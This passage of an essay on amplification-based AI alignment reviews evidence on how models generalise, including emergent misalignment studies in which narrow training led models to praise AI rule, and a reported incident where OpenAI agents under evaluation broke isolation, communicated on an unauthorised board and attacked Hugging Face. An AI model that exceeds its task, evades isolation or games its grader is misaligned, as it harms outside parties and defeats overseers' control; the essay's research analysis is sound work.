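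Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models correct answers to easy questions only. On hard questions about science, mathematics and general knowledge, the models usually improved 70% to 100% as much as they would have from training on hard questions. So a shortage of hard examples need not prevent models from doing well on hard questions, and Christiano can fairly cite this result against the view that generalisation beyond the training data is always unreliable.

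Both results probably depend on what the models had learned beforehand. A large model has already read a great deal of chemistry, and it mainly learns from a few easy examples that the user wants correct answers. It may have no such knowledge about a question that first arises in round twenty. Burns and colleagues also warned that a strong model might be much better at imitating human mistakes than a small model's mistakes, because it has read so much human writing. If H does the grading, a student that predicts H's mistakes perfectly will get full marks.

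### New games and new theorems

Recent models can do well on tasks they haven't seen before. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score from a leading model at the time was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

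The March score was out of date within six months as evidence that language models can't cope with unfamiliar problems. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from a more general ability to learn and how much from practice on similar games. They also depend on the surrounding software. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing what the model remembers. A city planning a tunnel can't try something, see what happens and try again, as a player in these games can.

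Mathematics offers a harder test, because a model can't have memorised the proof of a new theorem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Readers of those don't need to trust the model's reasoning, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the result in the manuscript. The rest have had no such check, and OpenAI says they could contain errors.

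The formally checked proofs are good evidence that a model's competence can extend well beyond its examples, but they don't show how often the model is right when nothing checks it. A system can produce a thousand bad proofs for each good one and publish only the good one, because the checker can identify it. To learn how reliable the model is unaided, mathematicians would have to count the errors in a random sample of the unchecked manuscripts. That count would be more informative about amplification than the theorems are, since most questions in a transit tree have no checker.

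### Narrow training that changes old answers

None of these results shows whether a model stays cooperative. In the most direct experiments on that question, researchers train a model on one narrow subject and then ask it about others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should rule over people or gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

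In one variation, the user explained that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned, even though the code was of the same sort, so the code alone wasn't responsible for the misalignment in the original experiment. The original model seems to have learned something from its examples about what kind of assistant would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

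Later experiments produced the same effect in several families of models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports was enough to cause the effect, and the change to the model's weights could be extremely small. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, a freely available model, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

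This is a measurable version of the worry about round twenty. If the new financing schemes contain a slant that nobody noticed, training on them might change how the assistant answers "What could go wrong with this design?", even though that question is still familiar.

In the same study, researchers also tried to repair the model by adjusting its internal activity towards honesty. The two best-reported methods raised its honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, above the original model's, but the adjusted model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% or 20.8% of the time, depending on the method. Christiano hopes that corrigibility is one coherent disposition that a model can learn as a whole. In this model at least, honesty and harmlessness deteriorated together, but restoring honesty did not fully restore harmlessness. A developer who tested only for honesty would have thought the repair was complete.

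Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to explain why narrow training makes a model's answers less aligned on some questions than on others. The training shifted the model's internal activity in fairly similar directions on the training questions and on unrelated ones. The model's internal activity on a question before training also partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The researchers varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task just as well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example.

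Before each round of amplification, developers could predict which old questions the new training was most likely to disturb, and retest those first. They would still need a broader check, because the predictions are imperfect and someone has to include the right questions in the list.

Emergent misalignment also gives some reason for hope, because if a few thousand examples of one bad habit can affect a model's behaviour broadly, examples of careful cooperation might do the same. Christiano's argument depends on something like this, since nobody can give examples of cooperation on every question in the tree. But the experiments measure blatantly bad answers, such as praise for AI rule, which a researcher or a grading model can easily recognise. Neither would easily notice that an assistant had become slightly less willing to mention soft ground.

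### Agents that left their test

*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's account, concludes that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and moved to contain the agents.

The agents were being tested on their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying to understand how the test was scored more than to steal the answers.

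More skill would not have prevented this, because the agents were competent at what they were doing. They went beyond the task people had given them, and the skill that the test was meant to measure made this possible. Armstrong describes this situation in his argument about powers, where an assistant that behaves acceptably with one set of options gets a larger set. The incident also bears on Christiano's hope that many copies will be safer than one. His scheme limits what the copies can send each other, but these agents found a way to communicate when they weren't supposed to communicate at all.

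A single incident can't establish a failure rate, and this one doesn't show whether unfamiliarity was the cause. The agents may have cooperated in training and behaved differently once they could reach a real company, or training may have taught them all along to pursue the score by any available means. Either way, a developer that was actively testing these agents took about a week after the attack ended to establish that they were responsible.

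### Questions without an answer key

Almost all the evidence about competence comes from questions whose answers can be checked. Researchers discovered KataGo's blind spot because it lost games that were played to the end. If the games had stopped halfway, KataGo's prediction of the winner would typically have been confident and wrong, and nobody would have had reason to doubt it. Dai's player would get no comparable result to show whether deleting a duplicate creature was a mistake.

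Training also depends on what can be checked. Models improve at mathematics and games because training can reward correct proofs and wins. On moral questions, training can only reward answers that people accept, and Wen and colleagues found that rewarding accepted answers can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Progress in mathematics therefore gives little reason to expect similar progress in ethics, except perhaps where an ethical question depends on facts or logic.

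Still, researchers could test the learned copy on such questions without knowing the right answers, because the copy only has to match the person. They could recruit a few hundred people, collect each person's judgements on thousands of everyday moral questions, with reasons, and train a model on these judgements and reasons alone. The same people would then spend several weeks reading about, discussing and answering a separate set of strange questions about duplicates, reversible deaths and created minds. The researchers would withhold those answers from the model and count how often it predicted them.

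People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers would need to repeat some questions. Suppose people repeat their own answer 85% of the time on both everyday and strange questions, and the model matches them 80% of the time on everyday questions but only 60% on strange ones. The model's shortfall then grows from 5 points to 25, so what it learned isn't carrying over well. If the shortfall stayed near 5 points, the argument that the questions outgrow the training data would be much weaker, at least for questions of that kind.

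An average could hide failures like the rings in Go, so a second team should have a large budget to search for strange questions on which the model and the people disagree. After the model has trained on whatever they find, the team should search again from scratch. The Go experiments suggest tracking whether each new search takes more effort than the last, since almost any model will resist attacks it has already trained on.

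The design could also test people's own judgement. Each person would answer the strange questions both immediately and after the weeks of reflection, and comparing the two answers would show how well H's quick replies stand in for H's considered ones. If people's views kept changing for as long as they thought, the model would have no settled answer to match, and Dai's worry would apply even to a perfect copy.

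A model could do well on every other part of the experiment and still not tell people what it predicts they would want to know, so the researchers would need to measure its conduct separately. They could occasionally give the model a chance to win a person's approval by leaving out a consideration that the person had earlier said was important, and count how often it did so on everyday questions and on strange ones. They would repeat the everyday questions after each new round of training, in case the new material had changed the old answers.
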